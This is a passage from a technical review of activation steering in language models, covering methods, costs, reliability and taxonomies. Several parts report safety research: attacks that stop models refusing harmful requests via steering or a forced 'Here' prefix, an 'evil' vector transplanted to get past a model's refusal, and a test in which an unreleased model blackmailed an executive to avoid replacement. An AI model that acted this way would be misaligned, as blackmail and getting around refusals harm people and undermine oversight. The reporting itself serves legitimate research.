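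In experiments, researchers steered three models, each with about one billion parameters or fewer, either to stop them from refusing requests or to give them an evil persona. They then used an algorithm that recovers a prompt from its activations, one token at a time. It recovered the original prompts from unedited activations but found no match for any steered activation, even at the first token. The closest candidate was usually the original prompt, which produced ordinary, unsteered answers.

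That search covers only prompts of the original length, so they also placed up to 64 examples of harmful answers before the request. With more examples, the model complied more often, but its activations moved further from the steered ones. The two attacks apparently both make the model comply, but through different activations. One of the enormous number of untested prompts could still closely match the steered activations.

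Success at steering a model into harmful behaviour therefore doesn't show that a user could achieve the same with text. Nor does the proof show that a model is safe from text attacks, since these don't need to reproduce the steered activations. Mishra and colleagues forced models to begin their answers with "Here" and measured how often they complied with 572 harmful requests:

| Model | No attack | "Here" | Steering |
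| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 3.8% | 92.8% | 99.0% |
| The same model with latent adversarial training | 0.0% | 0.0% | 91.0% |

Latent adversarial training trains a model to withstand perturbations to its activations. In this study, it blocked the simple attack completely but gave little protection against steering. The study detected compliance by matching phrases, which may count some evasive answers as successful attacks. The difference between the two attacks' results is still large enough to justify reporting them separately.

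### Memory and computing costs

People often recommend steering because it uses few computing resources. Stanford NLP's post argues that prompting uses only slightly more in long conversations, but its figures are inconsistent. A model stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. If x of the C tokens in the context belong to the steering prompt, the prompt takes up x/C of this memory.

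For the computation needed to generate each new token, the post gives the prompt's share as

x(2dₖ + dᵥ) / [4H² + C(2dₖ + dᵥ)]

where H is the model's width, and dₖ and dᵥ are the sizes of a key and a value. With H = 4,096, dₖ = dᵥ = 64 and a context of 16,384 tokens, this gives 0.014% for a 50-token prompt and 0.11% for a 400-token one. The post's text gives 0.0001% and 0.001%, and its table gives 0.008% and 0.06%. The formula also counts only one attention head per layer and leaves out the MLPs.

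We can correct this for a typical model of about 7 billion parameters. Assume 32 layers, 32 heads of size 128 with their own keys and values, and MLPs with three matrices and an inner width m of 11,008. Each layer then needs 4H² multiplications for the attention matrices, 3Hm for the MLP and 2HC to attend to the context. The prompt accounts for 2Hx of these, so its share is

2x / (4H + 3m + 2C)

| Tokens in context | Memory, 50-token prompt | Memory, 400-token prompt | Computation, 50-token prompt | Computation, 400-token prompt |
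| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 512 | 9.8% | 78% | 0.20% | 1.6% |
| 4,096 | 1.2% | 9.8% | 0.17% | 1.4% |
| 16,384 | 0.3% | 2.4% | 0.12% | 1.0% |

The post's claim that the overhead falls below 0.06% once the context exceeds 4,000 tokens is therefore wrong for both memory and computation. Its broader point about computation holds, since even a 400-token prompt adds little computation per new token.

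An edit takes far less memory and computation than a prompt. At two bytes per number, a 400-token prompt takes up about 210 megabytes in this model, and a steering vector takes up 8 kilobytes. Adding the vector at one layer requires 4,096 additions per token, while running the whole model requires about 7.5 billion multiplications per token at a context of 4,096 tokens. A rank-8 LoRA update to one square attention matrix needs 131 kilobytes and 65,536 multiplications per token, or nothing extra once it is merged into the matrix.

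The post also leaves out the compute needed to initially process the steering prompt, which is roughly the same as for generating that many tokens. If a 100-token question gets a 200-token answer, a 400-token steering prompt raises the number of tokens processed from 300 to 700. A service that uses the same prompt for everyone can avoid most of this by computing the prompt's keys and values once and reusing them. Editing therefore saves the most compute when exchanges are short and the steering prompt changes often. Some edits lose this advantage, such as Zou and colleagues' contrast vector, which requires extra runs of the model.

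## Which concepts can be steered

Some concepts are much easier to steer than others, but averages over many concepts, like those in the comparisons with prompting, hide these differences. Wehner and colleagues sorted the concepts researchers had tried to steer, as of 2025, into seven types and counted the papers that succeeded or failed with each type.

| Type of concept | Example | Succeeded | Failed |
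| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Behavioural traits | Honesty | 56 | 8 |
| Tasks | Giving the antonym of a word | 11 | 4 |
| Language and style | Positive sentiment | 10 | 0 |
| Knowledge and beliefs | Treating a false statement as true | 9 | 1 |
| Topics | Talking about weddings | 8 | 0 |
| Values and goals | Deciding by a particular ethical theory | 7 | 1 |
| Grammatical features | The gender of a noun | 6 | 0 |

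In total, 107 experiments succeeded and 14 failed, a success rate of 88%. The most popular individual concepts had higher success rates. Experiments succeeded in 17 of 18 attempts for truthfulness, 10 of 11 for refusal, and all 56 across harmfulness, toxicity, fairness, sentiment and privacy.

These rates are probably too high. Wehner and colleagues count an experiment as a success if it significantly improves a measure of the concept compared with the unedited model, so a small average gain can count even if the edit moves many inputs the wrong way or damages the text. They also warn that researchers are less likely to publish failures. If steering worked in half of all attempts, and researchers published every success but only one failure in eight, 89% of published attempts would be successes.

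Broader tests give less favourable results. *Steering off Course* tested two ways of inducing tasks, function vectors and task vectors, on up to 36 models from 14 families, compared with only a handful in the original studies, and found that their effectiveness varied substantially. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) steered three small models towards 150 concepts. Low-level features such as emoji use and punctuation style had much lower success rates than more abstract concepts. This fits poorly with the survey's perfect record for style and grammar, but that record comes from only 16 papers. Punctuation may be hard to steer because a fixed vector shifts the activations at every token, while punctuation marks belong at only a few.

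### Inputs that move the wrong way

A vector that works on average can still fail on individual inputs. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, tested contrastive activation addition on 40 datasets of two-option questions, using chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Qwen1.5 14B. At each of seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, they took the model's score for the answer that shows the behaviour and subtracted its score for the other answer. They fitted a line through the seven differences and called its slope the steerability. A negative slope means the vector has the opposite of its intended effect.

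In several datasets, almost half the questions had a negative slope. The average slope can be positive even then. For example, if half the questions have a slope of +3 and the other half have a slope of −1, the average is +1. For accepting correction, the slopes of most questions clustered around one high value, but for preferring a smaller reward sooner, they formed two clusters.

The answer format explains part of the variation in how well steering works. Tan and colleagues randomised which letter stood for the behaviour, yet their vectors for accepting correction still worked better when that behaviour was labelled B, and their vectors for self-awareness worked better when it was labelled A. Randomising the letters cancels the letter's direction in the average, but later layers may still respond differently to the vector depending on which letter stands for the behaviour. In many datasets,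 most of the variation remained unexplained.

Datasets that were easy to steer in one model tended to be easy to steer in the other, with a rank correlation of 0.77. Tan and colleagues conclude that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset. It might not be a property of the concept, though, because both models answered the same questions, and quirks in their wording could also produce the correlation.

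They also added instructions to the prompts that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Vectors that worked on the original prompts usually still worked, but less well on average. The vectors transferred somewhat worse when the instruction changed the unsteered model's behaviour more. This is a drawback because people usually steer a model to make it do something it doesn't normally do.

### What predicts reliability

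*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a master's thesis dated June 2025, looked for the cause of unreliable steering in the activations used to build the vector. It used 36 datasets of yes-or-no and A-or-B questions with Llama 2 7B Chat, building each vector from 250 pairs and testing it on 500 other questions. Steering shifted the model in the wrong direction on about a third of all test questions, and the share in individual datasets ranged from 3% to 50%.

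One predictor of success was directional agreement, the average cosine between each pair's difference δᵢ and the steering vector v:

agreement = (1/n) Σ δᵢᵀv / (‖δᵢ‖ ‖v‖)

Suppose one dataset has the differences (2, 1) and (2, −1), and another has (2, 6) and (2, −6). Both give v = (2, 0), but the agreement is 0.89 in the first and 0.32 in the second. The second coordinate might represent the answer letter and so change sign when the options swap places. It cancels in v but still lowers the agreement.

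The other predictor was d′, the measure of class separation that Hundia and colleagues used to choose layers. Both predictors had statistically significant rank correlations with steerability, the average effect and the share of questions that moved the wrong way. With 36 datasets, however, a correlation of about 0.33 is enough for significance, so a significant predictor may still be weak.

The lengths of the differences give a better idea of the size of the effect. A typical difference was about twice as long as v in the most steerable datasets and more than four times as long in the least steerable. Since the differences average to v, their average component along v is ‖v‖. If they all have length L, the agreement is ‖v‖/L, or about 0.5 for the most steerable datasets and less than 0.25 for the least.

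Higher agreement between training differences doesn't necessarily improve steering. The study built vectors from seven types of prompt, some with an added instruction or five worked examples. These additions made the differences agree much more closely, but no type of prompt steered clearly better than the others. Depending on the type, steering moved 29 to 43% of questions the wrong way. Using the same instruction in every pair adds a similar difference to each, whether or not that difference controls the behaviour.

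The study concludes that the problem lies in how the model represents some behaviours, and that these need a more flexible edit than a fixed vector. This is plausible, but the study tested only fixed vectors. Vectors from different types of prompt also often failed on different questions, so where one vector fails, another may work. Class separation may not reliably predict steering results either. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) cites work by Bas and Novak in which the two did not always match.

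### Traits that models already show or refuse to show

Some traits barely respond to steering because the model already shows them. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, built difference-in-means vectors for 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. A language model rated how strongly each answer showed the trait, from 0 to 100. They called a trait natural if it scored at least 70 without an edit and gained no more than 10 points from the strongest edit. They called it steerable if it started below 70 and gained at least 10 points. They called the rest intractable, including traits for which they could not build a vector. Each cell below gives the number of steerable, natural and intractable traits, in that order.

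| Group of traits | Example | Qwen3-8B | gpt-oss-20b |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clinician | Empathy | 10 / 6 / 1 | 10 / 6 / 1 |
| General | Sarcasm | 16 / 3 / 0 | 7 / 7 / 5 |
| Primary teaching | Patience | 2 / 6 / 0 | 1 / 7 / 0 |
| Agent | Resourcefulness | 0 / 9 / 0 | 0 / 9 / 0 |

Exaggeration, rudeness and hallucination were among the traits that gained most in Qwen, while ordinary assistant behaviour hardly changed. This is partly a ceiling effect, since a trait that starts at 95 out of 100 can gain at most 5 points. Subtracting the vectors might have weakened the natural traits, but Zeng and colleagues did not do this systematically.

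One of the intractable traits in gpt-oss was "evil", because the model refused to write the evil answers needed to build a vector. Zeng and colleagues therefore took a vector from a version that someone else had fine-tuned to be less safe, and added it to the original model. At the best layer and strength, the average evil score rose to 62, though with a standard deviation of 44. When the model still refused, it did so in its written reasoning, by returning to its safety policy. The original attempt therefore failed for lack of examples, and the model's activations could still be steered towards the trait.

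### Several concepts at once

Zeng and colleagues also steered all 171 pairs of the 19 general traits in Qwen3-8B, adding both vectors at layer 20 at the highest strength they used. They counted a pair as combining well if both traits still scored at least 50 and neither fell more than 20 points below its score when steered alone.

| Pair | Combined well | One trait dominated | Both lost more than 20 points |
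| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two natural traits | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| One natural, one steerable | 26 | 22 | 0 |
| Two steerable traits | 35 | 45 | 40 |

Both traits in a pair collapsed only when both were steerable. Conflict between the concepts may not be the only cause, because two vectors at full strength can push an activation up to twice as far as one. Natural traits also have an advantage, because the model shows them even without a steering vector.

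When two steering vectors were combined in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, one trait often dominated the other, and this seemed more pronounced when the vectors had equal length. Overlap between the vectors' directions is probably one cause. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) cites work in which adding vectors succeeded when they were nearly orthogonal, but also a finding that the directions for the Big Five personality traits, such as extraversion and neuroticism, depend on one another.

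*The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* argues that some interference is unavoidable, because a d-dimensional space can have at most d mutually orthogonal directions and a model may represent more than d concepts. The argument is correct, but the unavoidable interference may be small. When d is in the thousands, far more than d directions can be nearly orthogonal, so a shortage of dimensions doesn't explain large overlaps like those *ORBIT* measured between tones of voice.

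Placing the vectors at different layers creates another problem. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) points out that researchers usually fit each vector to unedited activations. Steering an earlier layer changes the activations at later layers, so the vectors there may point the wrong way. Fitting each vector with the earlier edits already applied, as in concept scrubbing, should reduce this mismatch.

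### Spill-over into other traits

Steering one concept can also change other traits unintentionally. Wehner and colleagues cite cases in which steering towards happiness made a model refuse fewer harmful requests, and steering awareness of gender increased bias about age. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) found that steering with features from sparse autoencoders also measurably affected many unrelated concepts, although correlations between features and concepts had given little sign of this. A few features affected only their own concept.

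Side effects depend on the method as well as the concept. *SteeringSafety* (2025) compared several methods for reducing extrinsic hallucination, in which a model invents facts. In Llama-3.1-8B, a vector from PCA also reduced intrinsic hallucination, in which the model contradicts the text it was given, while contrastive activation addition made it worse. For refusal, difference-in-means and an affine edit had the best ratio of intended effect to side effects, but still consistently changed social behaviours. Steering only when a condition was met often reduced side effects without weakening the intended effect.

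Vectors meant to steer different traits can have much the same effect. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* tested vectors for five agent traits in 1,800 runs. Without steering, 78% of the model's tool calls were questions to the user. All five vectors, including the one for deference, reduced this behaviour by 0.45 to 0.87 standard deviations. The paper concludes that the vectors mostly act along one axis of agency. The probe for caution about risk was more accurate than the one for deference, but the caution vector failed to produce the intended behaviour.

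Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) reports a similar link between an emotion and harmful behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5. In one fictional scenario, the model learned from emails that the company planned to replace it and that one of the executives responsible was having an affair. According to IT Brief New Zealand, an earlier, unreleased version of the model blackmailed the executive 22% of the time. Steering with a "desperate" vector raised the rate, and a "calm" vector lowered it.

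### Longer answers

The most detailed evidence on reliability comes from tests in which the model chooses between two answer tokens. Wehner and colleagues found little evidence about long answers or conversations with several turns. They cite preliminary work by Pres and colleagues in which vectors built from short answers did not steer long ones effectively, and a study by Scalena and colleagues in which the effect of steering faded as the answer continued. Zhu and Zhu's formatting tasks are a partial exception because a brief edit at the start had a lasting effect, but a format is easier to check than honesty or good judgement over several pages.

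### Tool calls

Steering can also control whether an agent uses a tool, such as a calculator or a search engine. To call one, the model writes a marker followed by the tool's name and arguments. *ASA* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that a linear classifier could predict from Qwen2.5-1.5B's activations whether a question needed a tool, with an AUROC above 0.999. Yet the model did not act on this information, calling a tool for only 11% of the questions that needed one and 15% of those that did not.

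Their method edits the activation at the last prompt token once, at layer 18:

f(h) = h + gα(v_k + βv)

Here v is the difference in means between questions that need a tool and questions that do not, and v_k is the same difference within one domain (code, mathematics, search or translation). A classifier picks the domain. Both vectors have length 1, and β sets the weight of v. The gate g is +1 if a second classifier is confident that the question needs a tool, −1 if it is confident that the question does not, and 0 otherwise.

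The table gives the published rates as counts, which match a test with 96 questions of each kind. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of the model's calls that were needed and the share of needed calls that it made.

| Method | Needed calls made | Unneeded calls made | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No edit | 11 | 14 | 0.18 |
| Prompt with examples | 20 | 26 | 0.28 |
| LoRA, rank 16 | 56 | 44 | 0.57 |
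| ASA | 34 | 5 | 0.50 |
| ASA without the gate | 35 | 48 | 0.39 |
| ASA with only the general vector | 38 | 8 | 0.54 |
| ASA with a random direction | 10 | 8 | 0.18 |

ASA tripled the number of needed tool calls and cut unneeded ones from 15% to 5%. The gate accounts for this reduction, since without it the model called a tool for half the questions that needed none. LoRA had a higher F1 but made many more unneeded calls. The vectors for separate domains reduced unneeded calls slightly but lowered F1.

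Wang and colleagues describe the calls as still valid, but the share with an acceptable tool name fell from 96% to 74%. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, F1 rose from 0.58 to 0.80. The largest gain was in mathematics, from 0.40 to 0.98, while translation stayed at 0.96. These figures may be optimistic because they use the best steering strength for each domain.

Even with the edit, Qwen missed almost two-thirds of the needed calls, although the classifier could identify nearly all of them. A simpler design would have the classifier insert the marker itself, but the main comparisons do not include this. Wang and colleagues also found that steering helps only if the model can already call tools.

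## How the methods are classified

A researcher can classify an edit by where its vector or matrix comes from, by the formula that applies it, or by the part of the model it changes. These properties can vary separately. For instance, Ye and colleagues kept the formula h + αv and changed only the source of v, and success rates varied widely. Published classifications disagree mostly because they group methods by different properties first and differ on which methods to include.

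### A taxonomy with three axes

Wehner and colleagues drew up the most detailed taxonomy, based on more than 130 papers. They treat every method as a pipeline in which a researcher finds how the model represents a concept, records the result as a "concept operator", and uses it to change the model.

The methods are classified on three axes. The first is how the researcher identifies the concept, which can be by reading activations, optimising for outputs, or learning features without labels. The second is whether the operator is a vector, a matrix or both. The third is whether the method changes activations or weights. Contrastive activation addition, for example, reads activations, uses a vector and changes activations. BiPO differs from it only in optimising for outputs, LoRRA only in changing weights, and MiMiC only in using both a matrix and a vector.

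An edit's category on the second axis does not determine what kind of map it applies. Adding a vector to an activation is a translation, while removing the same vector's direction is a linear map. Edits in different categories can also apply the same map. Wehner and colleagues list removal of a direction under vectors and null-space projection under matrices, but with a single direction u both compute h − uuᵀh.

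Methods that learn features without labels include sparse autoencoders and deep causal transcoding. Deep causal transcoding trains a set of vectors so that adding them at an early layer causes large, predictable changes at a later one. The vectors must be orthogonal so that they don't all produce the same effect. Someone has to work out what each vector does after training, because the method doesn't start from a chosen concept.

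Wehner and colleagues started from the 2023 papers by Turner, Li, Zou and their co-authors, followed citations in both directions and ran keyword searches. Their systematic search covers papers up to the end of August 2024, and they added later papers without aiming for completeness. They drafted the categories after a first, partial reading. Most of the rotation methods, fitted curves and learned flows came later, so the taxonomy covers them mostly with a few broad classes such as "rotation" and "non-linear manifolds".

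### What the taxonomy leaves out

Wehner and colleagues include a paper only if its method meets five conditions. The method must work on large language models, identify a representation of the concept, change the model's behaviour instead of only interpreting it, find the representation after training, and steer the model's intermediate representations.

The first condition excludes image generators, so MidSteer would qualify when it edits Llama 2 but not when it applies the same formula to SDXL. The fourth condition excludes networks designed around named concepts, such as the concept bottleneck models that Bartoszcze and colleagues describe, in which one layer must represent its input through concepts a person can understand.

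The last condition excludes soft prompts and decoding methods because neither directly edits the model's intermediate representations. A soft prompt is a set of trained vectors that replace ordinary token vectors in the input, so it acts before the first layer. Decoding methods act after the last layer, by changing the token scores or how the program picks a token. A single experiment can include methods on both sides of this boundary. Subramani and colleagues added the same kind of vector at layer 6 and at the initial token vectors, and only the layer-6 version steers an intermediate representation.

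Activation patching overwrites an activation in an intermediate layer with one from another run. Wehner and colleagues exclude it because they want methods that modify representations without fully replacing them. As an affine map, patching has W = 0 and b = s, where s is the activation from the other run. LoReFT grew out of a version of patching that overwrites only r of the d dimensions, so replacement and modification differ in degree.

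The distinction doesn't always hold in experiments either. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) both patched and steered one subspace of Qwen3.5-9B, which holds the model's estimate of the hidden state of a random process. Both edits set the subspace to a chosen belief and typically moved the predictions towards it, while a random belief had no such effect. Wurgaft and colleagues' curved paths would also fail the test if we applied it strictly, since they replaced whole activations with points on the curve.

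A better practical reason to keep patching separate is that it normally needs a second input that already has the desired property, while a steering method has to work on new inputs without one. Researchers also use patching mainly to find out where a model stores information.

### Other ways to divide the field

Bartoszcze and colleagues divide representation engineering into reading and control, as Zou and colleagues did. They count reading alone as part of the field, whereas Wehner and colleagues exclude papers that only do reading. The two categories overlap slightly, because Bartoszcze and colleagues' account of reading includes a formula for removing a direction from an activation, which is an edit.

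They also separate three kinds of target. A concept is a static property such as truthfulness, a task is a user query that the model could complete better with a useful representation amplified, and a function is a dynamic property such as writing correct Python code or seeking power. Wehner and colleagues use "concept" for all three. The three-way division is hard to apply because honesty and power-seeking are both tendencies in what a model writes, and researchers steer both with the same kinds of vectors.

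The two surveys also treat geometry differently. Bartoszcze and colleagues treat the linear representation hypothesis as the foundation of the field and warn that steering may be unreliable where it fails. Wehner and colleagues classify methods partly by the geometry they assume, which can be directions, fuzzy clusters or curved manifolds. Their scheme therefore accommodates non-linear spectral editing, which would be an exception in a scheme that assumes linearity.

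Xu and colleagues classify methods by the form of the map, which cuts across both previous classifications. Their only criterion is whether an edit changes a layer's weight matrix, its bias or both. This groups contrastive activation addition with BiPO because both add a constant vector, although Wehner and colleagues separate them by source. It also separates adding a vector from removing its direction, which the concept operator groups together. It includes any LoRA adapter, even one trained without a target concept. Because the formula is affine, it excludes gates, clamps and rotations to a fixed angle.

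*Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) organises more than 200 papers by the part of the model involved, such as token embeddings, the residual stream, attention heads, single neurons or sparse autoencoder features. It sorts methods for locating a behaviour into six classes (magnitude analysis, causal attribution, gradient detection, probing, vocabulary projection and circuit discovery) and methods for steering into three (amplitude manipulation, targeted optimisation and vector arithmetic). Besides control of a concept, it covers applications such as making training more efficient. It also covers token embeddings, which Wehner and colleagues exclude.

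Sorting methods by the component they edit is useful when writing the code, but it separates edits that compute the same thing. In the notation of Zhang and colleagues, an MLP's output is a sum over its neurons of each neuron j's activation times a fixed vector vⱼ. Raising that activation by α adds αvⱼ to the residual stream. Adding a sparse autoencoder feature with vector fⱼ to the residual stream adds αfⱼ. Both edits are translations by a vector from a list, although one acts on a neuron and the other on a feature.

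Several other works from 2026 define steering by whether a method changes the model's parameters. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026), which stress-tests steering methods, covers only edits made during inference that leave the parameters unchanged. *Inference-Time Control for Trustworthy Large Language Models*, a review of more than 230 papers, uses a similar rule. A survey by Xue and co-authors, which Hundia and colleagues cite alongside the two from 2025, also has "inference-time" in its title and describes steering as "predictive-state intervention". By contrast, *CLaS-Bench* (2026), a test of control over output language in 32 languages, defines steering as manipulating weights or activations. *AI Steerability 360* (2026), an IBM software toolkit, includes changes to decoding. LoRRA and decoding methods like DExperts therefore count as steering under only some of these definitions.

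The division into families can be just as arbitrary as the boundary around them. *FaithSteer-BENCH* groups contrastive activation addition under contrastive differences, inference-time intervention under directions derived from internal representations, and the vectors of Subramani and colleagues under optimisation methods. All three compute h + αv, and the families describe where v came from. The first two overlap even by that criterion, because inference-time intervention usually adds a difference in means, which is also a contrastive difference.

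### Twelve methods compared

The table lists the source of the concept separately from the map applied to the activation. W is the matrix in the map f(h) = Wh + b, and the rank of W − I is the number of dimensions in which the edit can vary with the activation h. For LoRRA, the rank given is that of each weight update. The last column describes the usual implementation.

| Method | Source of the concept | Form of the map | Rank of W − I | Change depends on the activation | Model's weights change |
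| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contrastive activation addition | Activations on paired texts | Translation | 0 | No | No |
| Inference-time intervention | Activations on true and false answers | Translation in selected heads | 0 | No | No |
| BiPO | Wanted and unwanted outputs | Translation | 0 | No | No |
| Sparse autoencoder feature, added | Features learned without labels | Translation | 0 | No | No |
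| Directional removal | Activations on contrasting texts | Linear | 1 | Yes | Optional |
| Conceptor | Activations on texts with the concept | Linear | Up to d | Yes | No |
| LEACE, two classes | Labelled activations | Affine | 1 | Yes | No |
| MiMiC | Labelled activations | Affine for the source class, no change for the rest | Up to d | Yes | No |
| LoReFT | Wanted outputs | Affine at chosen tokens | Up to r | Yes | No |
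| LoRRA | Activations under opposed instructions | Affine update to each adapted layer | Up to r | Yes | Yes |
| Conditional activation steering | Activations on contrasting texts | Translation behind a gate | – | Yes | No |
| Angular Steering | Activations on contrasting texts | Non-linear | – | Yes | No |

The entries in the fifth column vary with the definition of "depends". Wehner and colleagues have a similar column in their table of eight methods, and they mark LoReFT and spectral editing as adjusting to context, but not MiMiC or LoRRA. The formulas don't support that split. In the toy example, MiMiC moves the source mean by (2, 0) but h by (2.5, −1), and a LoRA update adds BAx, which varies with the input x. A narrower definition could count only methods with an explicit rule for whether to intervene, or how strongly. That would include conditional activation steering but exclude LoReFT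 and linear spectral editing.

### Where a change is stored

Wehner and colleagues call the line between editing activations and editing weights blurry, because a steering vector can be stored as a bias. Their taxonomy still puts two nearly identical methods on opposite sides of it. They class inference-time intervention as an activation edit and a 2024 method by Yin and co-authors, which trains only the bias terms of selected attention heads, as a weight edit. Both add a constant vector to the output of a few heads. The real differences are that Yin and co-authors train the vector on outputs, which the first axis already covers, and that a bias also acts on prompt tokens.

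Removing a direction can be an activation intervention or a weight edit. Arditi and co-authors (2024) removed a direction from the activations, and also edited weight matrices so that their outputs had no component along it. The two versions compute the same function if the weight edit covers everything that writes into the residual stream.

An edit can be folded into existing weights without changing its effect if it is affine, acts on a linear layer's output and is the same at every token. Conditional activation steering, Angular Steering, LoReFT and projection of the residual stream at one layer each fail to meet at least one of these conditions. For these methods, the distinction between editing activations and editing weights reflects a difference in what the model computes. Adila and colleagues extend the equivalence to other cases, but only to first order, and they warn that it may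 not hold when the changes are large.

Where an edit is stored still has practical consequences. A server that processes two users' requests together can add a vector for only one of them, while a changed bias affects both. An activation edit also has to run on every new input, whereas a weight edit is made once. *From Weights to Activations* (2026) argues on similar grounds that steering is a form of adaptation distinct from both fine-tuning and prompting, because it makes local, reversible changes without updating parameters. The paper aims to clarify the concept of steering rather than to sort every method. But reversibility doesn't distinguish steering very well, since one can also subtract an added bias or unload a LoRA adapter. The remaining criterion is whether the method updates parameters, which depends on where the edit is stored.

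Classifying methods by whether they change "weights" can be ambiguous, because the word could mean the model's original weights or the parameters trained for the edit. Wehner and colleagues list LoReFT as changing both activations and weights, and discuss it with methods that train weights. LoReFT keeps the model's original weights frozen and edits activations, but the edit has trained parameters. BiPO's vector is also trained, yet they class it as a pure activation edit. They also say that methods trained on outputs lie on a spectrum between representation engineering and fine-tuning, and cite a 2024 paper in which Jiang and co-authors derive LoRA and ReFT from one general algorithm.

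It is unclear whether LoReFT belongs in the taxonomy, because the second inclusion rule requires an identified representation of a concept. LoReFT plausibly learns something about formality when it is trained on formal answers, but on arithmetic problems it learns whatever lowers the loss, and nobody has identified a representation of a concept there. The formula is the same in both cases, so whether LoReFT meets the rule depends on how a researcher uses it.

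LoRRA derives its target from a contrast between activations, as a steering vector does, but stores the result in adapters. It is not strictly equivalent to adding a vector, because the adapters only approximate the target and their combined effect across several layers is a non-linear function of the original activation.

### Sparse autoencoders, noise and prefixes

"Steering with a sparse autoencoder" describes where the direction comes from, but the term covers at least three different maps. Adding the feature's direction fⱼ to h is a translation. Encoding the activation, raising the feature and decoding again also discards the reconstruction error, which varies non-linearly with h, so this map is non-linear. Setting the feature to a fixed value c while keeping the error gives h + (c − zⱼ)fⱼ, which is also non-linear because the feature's current value zⱼ is the output of a ReLU.

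Training an autoencoder's dictionary needs no labels, but someone still has to choose features from it. Wehner and colleagues cite methods that pick the features that best detect a concept in labelled texts, which is a way of reading activations. They also cite a method by Kharlapenko and co-authors that optimises a collection of features for the outputs it produces. The same autoencoder can therefore fall into any of the three groups on the first axis.

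Training that pushes activations towards noise is harder to classify. Several 2024 methods, including one by Zou and co-authors, fine-tune a model so that its activations on harmful inputs, or on information it should forget, resemble random noise. As in LoRRA, the training objective is defined on the activations, but no vector or matrix represents the concept. Wehner and colleagues classify these methods as training "without a concept operator", although their own pipeline is supposed to produce one. If the choice of harmful texts counted as identifying the concept, ordinary fine-tuning on labelled examples would count too.

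The scheme of Xu and colleagues avoids this difficulty because it groups all fine-tuning together, whatever the target. However, it does not distinguish these methods, which apply the loss to the activations, from training on refusals. If the training worked perfectly, the model would have noise in place of its normal activations on harmful inputs. Overwriting those activations with noise at inference would be patching, which Wehner and colleagues exclude.

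Prefix steering adds an ordinary vector, so it is easy to classify by its formula. It is a borderline case because an edited token can stand in for an added prompt token, as Zhu and Zhu proved for a single attention head. A soft prompt similarly uses a few trained vectors that later tokens attend to. Under the rule about intermediate representations, prefix steering is representation engineering and a soft prompt isn't, though the only relevant difference is the layer at which the vectors enter.

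Some researchers therefore prefer a single account of prompting and steering. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* describes both as changing a model's belief in latent concepts, with steering acting on the prior, the belief before the context is considered. This account classifies methods by their effect, so it would group prefix steering with prompting if the two changed behaviour in the same way, regardless of the formula or the layer.

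### Categories and performance

These classifications don't rank the methods. Wehner and colleagues chose the eight methods in their table for variety, preferring highly cited papers from leading conferences, and they say there are often too few unbiased comparisons to firmly conclude which method is better. They do compare individual design choices, but with little evidence. They found one relevant result on editing weights rather than activations, in which editing weights gave more control but damaged the output more. They know of no experiment that proves the general assumption that editing many layers works better than editing one.

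Results conflict on which form of edit steers better. In one cited comparison, by Chu and co-authors, projection steered better than addition. In another, by Luo and co-authors (2024), addition steered better than orthogonal projection but reduced the model's capabilities more.

Methods in the same category can also perform very differently. On *AxBench*, with Gemma-2-9B at layer 20, a vector trained with RePS scored nearly three times as high as one computed by difference-in-means. Both methods add one fixed vector at the same layer, so classifying them by the form of the map does not distinguish them.
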